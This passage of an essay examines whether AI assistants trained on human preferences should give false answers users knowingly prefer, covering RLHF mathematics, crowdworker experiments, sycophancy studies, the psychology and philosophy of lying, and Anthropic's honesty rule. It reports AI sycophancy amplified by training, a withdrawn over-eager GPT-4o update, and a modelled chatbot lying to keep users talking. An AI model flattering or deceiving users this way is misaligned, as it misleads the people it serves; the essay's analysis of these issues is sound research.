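# Should AI trained on human preferences supply fabrications that users knowingly prefer?

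## How preference training works and what a knowing preference for a fabrication is

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. People often prefer a false answer even when they can tell it from a true one. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American crowdworkers pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent to be in the model's training data. The instructions explained that in one answer ChatGPT acknowledges that it may not know, and that in the other it gives false information. The workers preferred the false answer about seven times in ten.

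ChatGPT sometimes gives ordinary users a similar choice, showing them two answers and asking which is better, and OpenAI can use their replies in training. So a developer has to decide what to do with a vote like this one, which expresses a *knowing preference* for a *fabrication*. A fabrication is content that is false or is presented as something it isn't. A preference is knowing when the person is aware that the content is a fabrication and still picks it over an honest alternative.

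### From a choice to a changed assistant

*Preference training* adjusts a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate as better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only been trained on web text just continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Before preference training, developers therefore train the model on example questions with good answers until it replies like an assistant.

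Then developers collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a *rater* picks one. Some raters are paid workers who follow long written instructions. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller contract for such data at about half a million dollars and six weeks. Other raters are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added these ratings as a training signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

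The training set contains only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Even when raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss. Lambert also warns that the "chosen" answer is often only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong. The record does not show why the rater chose an answer or what they knew at the time.

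The comparisons are too few to cover every answer an assistant might give, so developers fit a *reward model* to them, a program that scores new answers the way the raters would. Usually it is a copy of the language model itself with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rank sports teams from their match results:

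P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r, which turns any score, even a negative one, into a positive number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being picked. If A leads by 1, raters should pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88%.

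Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. If seven in ten raters prefer a confident invention to an admission of ignorance, the best fit scores the invention higher by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The score has no separate component for truth, so truth raises it only to the extent that raters picked true answers or answers with features that tend to go with truth.

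In the last step the assistant writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high scorers more likely. Developers hold this in check with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. One reason, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, is that the reward model is accurate only on answers like those the raters compared; another is that without the penalty the assistant can collapse into a few high-scoring replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. This trade-off has an exact solution for each prompt:

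p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is one possible answer to the prompt, p_old(y) is the chance that the starting model gives it, p_new(y) is the chance after training, and r(y) is its score. The developer sets β (beta), a positive number that fixes how hard the training pushes towards reward. Z is the sum of p_old(y) × exp(β × r(y)) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In short, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward). (Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues put beta the other way up, so that in their formulas a large beta keeps the model close to its start.)

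The exponential comes from balancing reward against the penalty. When reward minus penalty is as high as possible, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another can't increase it. This requires r(y) − (1/β) × log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) to be the same for every answer, and solving for p_new(y) gives the formula.

Say the starting model, faced with a question it cannot answer, invents something 10% of the time and otherwise admits that it does not know. If seven raters in ten prefer the invention, the gap is 0.85. The trained model then invents 21% of the time with β at 1, 59% with β at 3, and 88% with β at 5. Training does not aim to match the raters' 70%, and the rate of invention can exceed it. When β is high enough, a moderate majority preference becomes close to a fixed habit, and the three raters in ten who wanted candour rarely get it.

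Real training only approximates this, because reward models come from limited data and algorithms stop short of the exact solution. The formula is still a good guide to the direction of change. An answer that the starting model would never give has an old probability of zero, and no reward can raise it, so this kind of training works by amplifying tendencies the model already has. The same is true of the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, but aims at the same solution.

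In 2026 preference training is one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones. Language models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix behind the latest models. When OpenAI listed what its reward signals for answers are meant to capture, it included "do users like them" along with correctness, safety and the company's own rules for model behaviour. A rating in favour of a fabrication is therefore only one of the signals used in training, and a developer can give it more or less weight.

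### Four ways of preferring a fabrication

How much weight it deserves depends on what the person was choosing, and "preferring a fabrication" can mean at least four things.

Enjoying labelled fiction is the harmless kind of knowing preference. A user who asks for a ghost story may rate a frightening version above a dull one, knowing that both are invented. Lambert prints two machine-written poems about an optimistic goldfish to show that some comparisons have no right answer. One of them repeats the myth that goldfish remember for only three seconds, but a rater who prefers that poem is not endorsing the myth. The lines of a story, poem or role-play are *performative assertions*, which both parties understand are not the speaker's own claims.

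The crowdworkers chose statements they knew to be false. Their prompts were factual questions, and the invented reply had the form of a *sincere assertion*, a statement offered as the speaker's own claim about what is true. The workers knew it was false only because the experimenters had told them. The training set leaves out that notice, so it contains a factual question with a confident false answer marked as the better one.

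The problem with an inauthentic work is its origin. For example, a reader might know that an assistant wrote a "lost letter" and signed it with a dead poet's name, yet prefer it to the poet's real letters. The letter is inauthentic because the poet didn't write it, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

Users may also ask for flattery they know is false. A novelist after a bad day might ask the assistant to call her draft wonderful, adding that she knows it isn't. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for a model's habit of agreeing with or praising a user when the facts call for correction, but here the user has requested it. People do seem to want something similar. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose which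 to keep talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that its advice was the most useful. This suggests that they liked its company rather than misjudged its quality. However, they had only tried each style of conversation, so they knew less about what they were choosing than someone who knows that a system will praise whatever they say.

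People may rate a candid model poorly because they dislike its manner, rather than because they want flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 398 people to discuss policy or revise emails with one of four versions of the same model. In a separate test, the version instructed to put accuracy first kept to the truth under a user's pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. People still found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. But the two versions instructed to flatter scored no better with users than the plain model did, so people may have been reacting to a manner they found cold. The result does show how far an *expressed preference*, meaning what someone chooses, rates highly or asks for at the moment of judgment, can differ from declared values. In an international survey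 that Naveed and Fain cite, people named truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI.

### The ordinary case, in which the person is fooled

Most worry about preference training concerns people who don't know that the answers they prefer are flattering or false. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model, which affirmed what some of them had done but not others. Those it affirmed were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Each person talked to only one version of the model, so nobody chose flattery over candour, and as far as anyone can tell, they took what it said as advice.

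Giving a fooled rater the missing fact and asking again should, in principle, lower a high rating that rested on the mistake. So should hiring raters who already know the fact. Better-informed raters are the usual remedy for bad ratings, but they would not obviously change a knowing preference, because the crowdworkers already had the relevant fact when they chose.

However, it is easy to overestimate how often raters know that an answer contains a fabrication, because they can miss a correction in the text. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how readers' belief in a false statement changes when a model's answer objects to it indirectly or mixes objection with agreement. Most forms of objection did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. A developer who finds a disclaimer in a highly rated answer therefore cannot infer that the rater took it in.

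The training data does not show whether a rater knew that the answer they chose was false. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour an answer that agrees with a user's false belief: the rater shares the belief, or the rater does not share it but finds the agreeing answer kinder. In both cases, the data records only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected.

### The question and the decisions it needs

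Should training follow such ratings? Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues put it to developers as a choice between factual accuracy and users' taste for confident, appealing answers. That is too coarse for the ghost story, where hardly anyone would want the ratings thrown out, and it leaves open what to do about the novelist. A developer also has more options than obeying a rating or deleting it, such as following it only where the conversation makes the fabrication plain. Choosing well among them means settling several things, in roughly this order:

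1. What do people choose when they know that a statement is false, and is it the falsehood they like or something that comes with it, such as a confident tone?
2. Does an assistant deceive anyone by supplying a falsehood on request? *Deception* here means trying to create a false belief that the other person has not agreed to and would not agree to.
3. Where there is no deception, does a forged or machine-made work still lack something of value that a genuine one has?
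4. Can an illusion be good for the person who chooses it?
5. What does a model learn from these ratings if developers use them unchanged, and does the fabricating stay with the users who wanted it?
6. Which preferences should the training optimize: the expressed ones, the *informed* ones that people have once they hold the relevant facts, or the *reflective* ones that they endorse after time and thought?
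7. When should an *honesty norm*, a rule limiting what a model may assert whatever the user would rate highly, override the request, and how can a developer test whether the trained model keeps to it?

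## What people choose when they know a statement is false

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues ran four experiments with 300 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short online tasks. The preference for invented answers appeared in two of the experiments. The other two tested whether people want an assistant to mark which of its statements are false. Each person made five choices between prepared ChatGPT answers and earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work.

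In the marking experiments, one answer was ordinary ChatGPT text. The other was the same text with true sentences bolded and underlined, false ones greyed and crossed out, and opinions left unmarked. The experiments on admitting ignorance used the pairs of answers about recent events.

Both kinds of experiment had two versions. In the simple version, people only chose between two answers. In the other, the answer they rejected disappeared after they chose, and they had to judge whether a particular sentence in the remaining answer was true. If they judged wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds before trying again.

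| Choice on offer | Check afterwards | People | Chose the unmarked or false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked answer or marked answer | No | 74 | 223 of 370 (60%) |
| Unmarked answer or marked answer | Yes | 75 | 192 of 375 (51%) |
| False answer or admission of ignorance | No | 71 | 247 of 355 (70%) |
| False answer or admission of ignorance | Yes | 80 | 273 of 400 (68%) |

People split almost evenly over the marks when they faced a check. The check barely changed their preference for a false answer over an admission of ignorance.

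The same people said they cared about accuracy. In the last of these experiments, they rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the statement that it should provide information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. Without the check, the averages were 4.11 and 3.17. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who believe in healthy food and buy junk food, which treats the choice as a lapse. But the participants may have been answering two different questions, how an assistant should behave and which of two disappointing answers they would rather read.

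### How strong the numbers are

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues tested each result with chi-square, which measures how far a split departs from the one expected by chance. In the first marking experiment, the 370 choices split 223 to 147, whereas an even split would have been 185 each way. This gives a chi-square of 15.6. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so the preference looks reliable.

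However, the test treats the 370 choices as independent, even though 74 people made five choices each. Someone who hates crossed-out text will probably reject it all five times.

It's possible to correct for this. Score each choice 1 if the person picks the unmarked answer and 0 if they don't, and call the variance of one score v. If the choices were independent, the total of one person's five scores would have variance 5v. If any two scores from the same person have a correlation of r, then each of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of scores adds rv, and the variance becomes 5v + 20rv, or 5v × (1 + 4r). Chance alone then produces bigger swings than the test allows for, by a factor of 1 + 4r, so:

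corrected chi-square = chi-square / (1 + 4r)

The paper does not report r, but we can check how the results change across its range. At r = 0.5, the chi-square for the marking result falls from 15.6 to 5.2, which is still significant. It stops being significant at an r of about 0.77 and falls to 3.1 at r = 1, where each person's five choices amount to a single choice. The preference for the false answer over the admission of ignorance remains significant even at r = 1, where its chi-square falls from 54.4 to 10.9, or from 53.3 to 10.7 in the version with a check. In this worst case, 70% of 71 people prefer the false answer, with a margin of error of about eleven points.

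The evidence that the check affects the marking result is weaker. Comparing the 60% directly with the 51% gives a chi-square of about 6.2, which is no longer significant if r exceeds roughly 0.15. A correlation of that size would be unsurprising, so there is little reason to be confident that taking responsibility for an answer makes people want the marks.

Breakdowns by type of person are even weaker evidence. The paper reports a very strong link between education and choice in the last experiment, but this is partly because the only two participants with just a high-school education picked the honest answer in nine of their ten choices. The counts by education also add up to 404 choices, and those by gender to 405, although the experiment had 400.

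Some participants may not have been paying attention. Those who kept the marked answer could tell from the formatting whether a sentence was true, yet they judged only 136 of 183 sentences correctly, or 74%. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues take this as a sign of serious engagement, since guessing among three options would score 33%. But 74% seems low when the formatting showed the answer. Still, people who clicked without looking can't explain a 70% majority, because the two answers swapped sides at random and their clicks would have pulled the results towards an even split.

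Inattention matters more for whether people chose knowingly. Of the 273 times people chose the false answer and then faced a check, they judged the sentence correctly 232 times and wrongly 41 times. If everyone who was wrong had guessed, and an equal number had guessed correctly, that leaves 191 knowing choices of the false answer (232 minus 41). The same calculation gives 107 knowing choices of the admission of ignorance. On this rough estimate, 64% of the knowing choices went to the false answer, compared with 68% of all choices.

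### What the choice was between

So people probably do prefer a false answer to an admission of ignorance, at least for the experiment's prepared questions. It's less clear what they liked about the false answers.

I think we can mostly set aside the marking experiments here. People who picked the unmarked answer had just seen the marked one next to it, so they gave up no information by rejecting the marks. In their comments, they called the unmarked version neater and the marked one more convenient for checking facts. An answer full of crossed-out sentences is also strange, because an assistant that has identified a sentence as false could leave it out.

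Ugly formatting can't explain the results of the other two experiments, but neither experiment offered a true and informative answer. Someone who wants to know who won a recent match learns nothing from either reply. When people are told only to select the response they prefer, they may choose the false one because it at least looks like an answer.

The participants also had little at stake. They were reading somebody else's exchange with ChatGPT, and none of them had to act on what it said. They had to wait 30 seconds if they misjudged a sentence, but they faced no harm from relying on a falsehood. A person about to book a flight might choose differently. But paid raters are in much the same position as these crowdworkers, since they compare answers to questions that they did not ask and do not need answered. The low stakes therefore make the experiments a worse guide to what users want,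 but perhaps a fair guide to what paid raters would reward.

Language models seem to choose differently from people. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues gave ChatGPT each participant's age, gender and education and had it choose in their place. It picked the admission of ignorance 71% of the time without the check and 87% with it, compared with 30% and 32% for the participants. Developers who use models in place of human raters may therefore collect fewer votes for fabrication, though the study tested one model from 2024.

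### When a true answer is also available

In the closest follow-up, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) added the missing option, a refusal to answer. They showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, and each question came with a true answer, a false answer or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four, with or without a short reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and they also rated the accuracy of the true and false answers.

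People were most satisfied with true answers, which averaged about 3.8, but they still rated false answers (about 3.0) far above refusals (between 1.2 and 1.9). They also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, about 3.1 compared with 3.9.

These raters did not fully know they were preferring false answers, because nobody told them which answers were false. An accuracy rating of 3.1 out of 5 is closer to doubt than to knowledge that an answer is false. If an answer may well be right, preferring it to no answer is a reasonable gamble. That justification does not apply to the crowdworkers in the earlier study, who knew that the answer was false.

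The refusals were also unusually bad. Most questions had a known answer, but the AI said only that it was unable to answer. When it added that it had found too little or conflicting information, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91 among people who saw only two refusals, which closed about two-fifths of the gap between refusals and false answers. Giving a reason made no significant difference among people who saw four refusals. Some of the dissatisfaction with honest refusals therefore seems to come from their curtness, but a politer refusal won't remove all of it.

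Although people disliked individual refusals, the groups that had seen them rated the assistant as a whole about as highly at the end as the group that had seen none, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. People also agreed fairly strongly, at 4.1 out of 5, that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. The statement that they would rather get some answer than none scored only 3.0. Preference training usually works from comparisons of single answers, so it would capture the dislike of each refusal but not how little refusals harmed the assistant's reputation.

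Nahar and colleagues also measured how uncomfortable each person was with uncertainty. The most uncomfortable people gave higher overall ratings to the assistant that never refused, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for true and false answers differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for the people who minded uncertainty least. The people most uncomfortable with uncertainty would therefore be the least able to notice if a developer relaxed the assistant's standards to please them.

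Neither study offered a useful answer with its uncertain parts marked. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues for this kind of reply, in which the assistant answers but flags the date or line of code it is unsure of. The paper accepts that constant hedging annoys people, and suggests that flagging only the doubtful detail would be less intrusive. Researchers could easily repeat the crowdworkers' choice with such an answer as a third option. If most people switched to it, we could conclude that they had been choosing a substantive answer over an empty one. Until someone runs that test, I would read the 70% as a preference for getting an answer. Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred true answers to false ones by about three-quarters of a point, so there is no sign that people were drawn to falsity itself.

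### Lies that spare people's feelings

Sometimes, though, people want a falsehood because the truth is unpleasant. There is little research on this with AI systems, but a good deal on which falsehoods people accept from each other.

In *Community standards of deception* (2022), Emma Levine, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied when people think lying is right. She concludes that they approve of a lie when it prevents *unnecessary harm*, which depends on how much the truth would hurt and how much good it could do in the long run. In one experiment, described by Chicago Booth, a manager knows that an employee will lose their job within the month, and the employee asks for news on a Friday afternoon. Just under 23% of participants thought it was acceptable for the manager to lie, compared with 52% when the employee was getting married the next day.

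Levine found eight situations in which most people approved of lying. They approved when the listener was emotionally fragile, close to death or likely to find the truth confusing, and when the listener needed to save face in public or concentrate on something important. They also approved when the matter was trivial, subjective or out of the listener's control. People judged lies similarly whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the listener or an outsider. One participant wanted friends to be honest about a bad outfit at home, where there was time to change, but to lie about it once they were all at the bar.

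The outfit example applies quite well to the novelist who asks an assistant to call her draft wonderful. She is upset, which is a reason to lie, but she can still revise the draft if she hears the truth. If the book were already printed and she were about to read from it on stage, most of Levine's participants would probably approve of the lie. A friend usually knows which of these situations she is in, but an assistant may have only her message to go on.

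Another difference is that the employee in Levine's story does not know the manager is lying, whereas the novelist knows the praise is false as she reads it. People who approve of the manager's lie are approving of a general practice under which others will sometimes mislead them. Levine's results are therefore evidence about when people want to be protected from the truth, but only indirect evidence about whether they enjoy comfort they know is false.

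### Whether the liar means well

People also care about why someone lies. Across three studies, *Are liars ethical* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) found that people judged those who lied to benefit others as more moral than those who told the truth. The first study compared altruistic lies with selfish truths. The second used a game with an element of chance to separate the effects of the lie, the speaker's intention and the result. In an interview for Wharton's *Is Every Sin a Lie* (2014), the researchers said that when people say "Don't lie to me", they really mean "Don't be really selfish".

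This condition is harder for an assistant to meet. Whether or not an AI can have intentions, the company that trains it has interests, and one of them may be to keep people talking. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) examines what would happen if a companion chatbot served that interest alone. The paper presents a mathematical model and no experiment, but it shows how kindness and profit can conflict.

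In the model, a user either needs emotional support or is fine. The user starts with a probability p of needing support, and keeps talking only if that probability reaches a threshold x. The chatbot knows the truth and gains whenever the user keeps talking. When p is below x, its best strategy is always to tell people in need that they need support, and to tell people who are fine the same thing with probability:

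lie rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − x) / x)

Suppose p is 0.3 and x is 0.5. Out of 100 users, the chatbot truthfully tells 30 that they need support and lies to 30 of the 70 who are fine (about 43%) by telling them the same thing. A user who gets the message can work out that it is true half the time, which is just enough to keep them talking. Without any messages, all 100 would have left.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lying leaves users no worse off, which is correct if the comparison is with a chatbot that tells them nothing. In the model, a user scores x for leaving when fine and 1 − x for staying when in need, so in this example the average score is 0.35 with either the lying chatbot or no messages. With a chatbot that always told the truth, the average would be 0.5, so the lying removes the whole benefit of honest messages.

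In a more encouraging result from the model, the chatbot has to lie less to users who have some independent sense of how they are doing, and it can't fool users who know their own state perfectly. A user who asks for false praise and knows it is false is close to having that perfect knowledge. The larger danger is that a company might use people's fondness for kind lies to defend lies that serve the company.

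People may also ask for kind lies too often. Le and Chopik, in *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, review evidence that people overestimate how much the truth will hurt. In experiments by Levine and Taya Cohen, people told to be honest in their daily conversations found it more pleasant, and felt closer to others, than people had predicted. Le and Chopik still accept some white lies, such as those about a gift or someone's cooking. But if people misjudge how honesty will feel, a request for flattery may partly reflect that mistake, and the novelist might have been happier with gentle criticism than she expected.

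Their review also mentions that people punish someone who admits that lying is occasionally acceptable more harshly than someone who says honesty is always the best policy but lies anyway. So users might enjoy kind lies and still object to a company that announced a policy of telling them.

### Excusing a falsehood without believing it

The remaining research is mostly about politics, where people often put up with statements they know to be false. In *It could have been true*, Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, asked people to reflect on how a falsehood could have been true if circumstances had been different. Doing so made a falsehood seem less unethical to tell when it suited their politics. They then thought better of the politician who told it and wanted less punishment. The effect was weaker for falsehoods that did not suit their politics.

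In later experiments reported by Medical Xpress (2022), people also excused a statement they knew was false more readily after imagining how it might become true. They were more lenient because its broader meaning seemed true to them, and asking them to think carefully before judging did not prevent this. A review, *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation*, adds that repetition can also make people more lenient by dulling their emotional reaction to a falsehood.

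Effron's participants were judging politicians, so I can only guess how these findings apply to an assistant. I suspect the imagination effect would carry over fairly well. The answers a language model invents are usually plausible, so it is easy to imagine a world in which they were right. A rater might think "that's wrong, but it's the kind of thing that could have happened" and mark the answer down less than it deserves. Repetition could also matter for people who use an assistant every day. Partisanship should matter only on political questions, or for users who have become loyal to a particular product.

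Tolerance of a known falsehood can even turn into admiration for the person who tells it. In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) wanted to explain why many supporters of Donald Trump saw him as authentic even though, in a survey after the 2016 election, most of them recognised one of his best-known claims as false. They ran two experiments about an invented college election, with 424 and 400 people.

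Participants ranked paintings and learned their supposed personality type, which the experimenters had assigned at random. One of the two candidates shared their type. The main issue was a ban on alcohol, which some published research supported. In the honest version, the candidate who opposed the ban correctly said that the research had not passed peer review. In the lying version, he said the same thing even though participants had just read that the research had passed, and he added a sexist remark about the researchers who did it. Participants then rated his authenticity from 1 to 7.

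The first experiment also varied whether the incumbent seemed to serve students or only himself. When he seemed self-serving, people who shared the outsider's type rated the lying outsider 5.61 and the honest one 3.68. When he seemed to serve students, they rated the liar 3.46 and the honest candidate 4.46. People of the other type never rated the liar significantly higher. In the second experiment, the aggrieved group was an established one that felt the college was turning against it. The results followed the same pattern with a smaller gap, 5.22 for the liar and 4.71 for the honest candidate. Trump and Clinton voters responded in much the same way.

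Because the lie always came with the sexist remark, we can't tell how much of the effect the lie caused. I also doubt that much of the effect applies to assistants. The lying candidate earned his supporters' trust by giving up his standing with people in power, and an assistant has no such standing to lose. Some users may feel that AI companies' rules are illegitimate and like a model that breaks them, but that liking for rule-breaking would tell us little about whether they want false answers to questions about last week's news.

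The more useful part of Hahl and colleagues' theory is its distinction between a *common-knowledge lie*, which everyone can see is false, and a *special-access lie*, where the speaker is supposed to know something the audience doesn't. Their candidate told a common-knowledge lie, and so does an assistant that praises a draft its author has just called bad. The false answers about recent events were common-knowledge lies only because of the experimenters' notice. For a user who doesn't get that notice, the same answer is much closer to a special-access lie.

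## Whether a falsehood the user asked for is a deception

When both people in a conversation know that a statement is false, it isn't obvious that either of them has lied. On the standard philosophical definition, to lie is to assert something you believe to be false, intending to deceive your listener about it. Bernard Williams gives a version of this definition in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Lying and deceiving are still different. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one, and a critic who tells a terrible poet "I've never read anything like it" may deceive him with a true sentence.

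On this standard definition, an assistant that gives the novelist the false praise she asked for isn't lying, because it isn't trying to change her mind about the draft. But several philosophers have abandoned the definition because people sometimes lie without aiming to deceive anyone.

### Lies that fool nobody

In *The Definition of Lying* (2006), Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam. The dean knows it, and the student knows that the dean knows, but the dean punishes only students who confess. So the student says "I did not cheat." He doesn't expect the dean to believe him and only wants to escape punishment, yet it seems right to call his denial a lie.

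Roy Sorensen named these cases in *Bald-Faced Lies!* (2007). He defines lying as asserting what you don't believe, whether or not you intend to deceive. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" doesn't believe it but isn't lying, so the definition works only if his line doesn't count as an assertion.

Carson answers that a liar *warrants* the truth of what he says, meaning that he gives the listener a kind of guarantee. The student gives the dean this guarantee, though it is worthless, while the actor gives the audience none. Don Fallis, in *What Is Lying?* (2009), appeals instead to a norm of conversation, "do not make statements that you believe to be false." A liar breaks this norm while believing it is in force. Critics replied that a sarcastic remark seems to break it too, and Fallis later narrowed the definition to cases where the speaker means to communicate the falsehood.

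Some philosophers still think the definition of lying should include deception. Jennifer Lackey argues that the student is deceptive in a broader sense because he withholds the confession the dean needs. That may be right about the student, but it doesn't change much for the novelist, because the assistant withholds nothing she has asked to know.

A listener's knowledge of the truth isn't enough to make a false statement innocent. The dean knows the truth, but he never told the student that he could say whatever he liked. The novelist did tell the assistant that, which released it from the guarantee that normally comes with an answer, so its praise isn't a lie on Carson's account, Fallis's or the standard definition.

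Like the dean, the crowdworkers who preferred false answers about recent events knew that the answers were false, but the questions contained no request for an invented answer. A person who wrote those answers while believing them false would have been lying to every reader, including those who knew they were false. So a rater's knowledge that an answer was false does not show that anyone had permission to give it.

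### When the presumption of truthfulness is suspended

People can permit falsehoods without asking for them. Theatre audiences don't ask actors to say false things, and poker players don't ask each other to bluff. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and law professor at UCLA, explains such cases in *Speech Matters* (2014).

Shiffrin thinks lying is wrong because it damages sincere speech, which is people's only precise way of finding out what someone else thinks. People can't see into each other's minds, so listeners need to be able to presume that a speaker means what she says. A lie presents something the speaker doesn't believe as her belief. This does damage even when the listener isn't deceived, so false beliefs have little to do with why Shiffrin thinks lying is wrong.

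The presumption doesn't hold in what Shiffrin calls *suspended contexts*. Suspending it is justified if a valuable purpose depends on the suspension, and if people can tell that the presumption is suspended and why. A play meets both conditions, because it couldn't exist if every line had to state the actor's own beliefs, and anyone in the audience can see that it is a play. Some polite formulas, such as "fine, thanks" from someone with a headache, probably meet them too.

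A suspension can also be limited to one subject. Shiffrin discusses a murderer at the door who demands to know where his victim is hiding. She thinks he has lost his claim to a truthful answer about the victim's whereabouts, but not about everything else. Even enemies need some way to speak sincerely to each other, or they could never agree to stop fighting.

These conditions sort the requests an AI assistant receives fairly well. Role-play meets them because the user sets it up and can enjoy it only if the presumption of truth is suspended. A company that printed "for entertainment only" under every answer to cover itself would not meet them. Users could see the notice, but someone who asks when a pharmacy closes needs a true answer, and suspending the presumption would defeat that purpose.

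The novelist's request passes less easily than the role-play. She made the suspension herself, so she knows about it. It is less clear that its purpose depends on falsehood, because an assistant could also comfort her by saying true things about how hard revision is. But if she wants to hear those particular words, true statements can't replace them. The suspension also covers only her. If she forwards the praise to her publisher without her request, the publisher will take it as a real opinion.

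### Whether anyone can consent to being deceived

Agreeing to be deceived is odd. If you know exactly which falsehood someone will tell you, it can't fool you, but if you don't know, it is hard to see what you have agreed to. Three cases address this problem in different ways.

The guest at a surprise party hasn't agreed to be lied to. Her friends tell her they are going out for a quiet dinner, guessing that she would have agreed if they could have asked. The guess is usually safe, because the lie does her little harm and they reveal it within a few hours. But they can guess wrong, because some people hate surprise parties.

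Participants in research can give real consent to deception in advance. Franklin Miller, David Wendler and Leora Swartzman proposed a way to do this in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005). On the consent form, researchers tell people that some part of the study has been deliberately misdescribed, that an ethics panel has checked that the description of the main risks is accurate, and that the deception will be explained at the end. Participants agree to a kind of falsehood without knowing the specific one. This *authorized deception* can still deceive people. When Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tried it in a 2010 experiment on pain, the warning did not reduce the placebo effect.

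A person who says "tell me it's good, whatever you think" already knows what the answer will be. She has agreed to hear a falsehood without agreeing to believe it, and she need not believe it when she hears it.

A little probability makes the difference between requested praise and an ordinary white lie clearer. Suppose a poet thinks there is a 40% chance that the assistant rates her poem as good. After hearing praise, Bayes' rule tells her to revise that to:

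P(good | praise) = 0.4a / (0.4a + 0.6b)

Here a is the chance that the assistant praises a poem it rates as good, and b is the chance that it praises one it rates as bad. If it is following her instruction, it praises either way, so a and b are both 1 and her estimate stays at 40%. Suppose instead that she made no request, and the assistant praises every good poem and, out of tact, half of the bad ones. Then b is 0.5, and her estimate should rise to 57%. If the poem is bad, the tact has moved her estimate in the wrong direction, even though she knows that the assistant is tactful.

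However, the assistant could still mislead the poet despite her request. Suppose it finds something specific to admire in nine out of ten good poems but only three out of ten bad ones. Specific praise should then raise her estimate of the chance that her poem is good to 67%, whatever she asked for. An assistant that invented convincing details for a bad poem would be misleading her in a way that she probably didn't have in mind. The same goes for a false claim that magazines are looking for exactly this kind of work. She asked only to hear that the poem is good, and she might act on the claim by submitting it.

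She could also ask for something closer to authorized deception, such as comments on her next ten poems that include some unmarked compliments the assistant doesn't mean. She wouldn't know which compliments were false, so some could fool her. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers to explain a deception to participants as early as they can. An assistant has no set point for such an explanation unless the user asks for one or the developer builds one in.

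### Anthropic's rule

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants its assistant Claude to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to keep a stricter standard of honesty than most people do. They say that Claude should not even tell someone that it loves a gift it dislikes. Honesty isn't one of the document's hard constraints, which are absolute limits, but they want it to work almost like one.

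One of their reasons is that Claude talks to so many people that a seemingly harmless lie in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. Another is that people will increasingly need to rely on what AI systems tell them about the world and themselves.

Askell and Carlsmith apply the honesty norms only to sincere assertions. They exempt performative assertions, which include brainstorming, persuasive essays, role-play and lies that the user asks Claude to tell them. This is close to the view of Carson and Fallis, since the user's request removes the guarantee that the statement is true.

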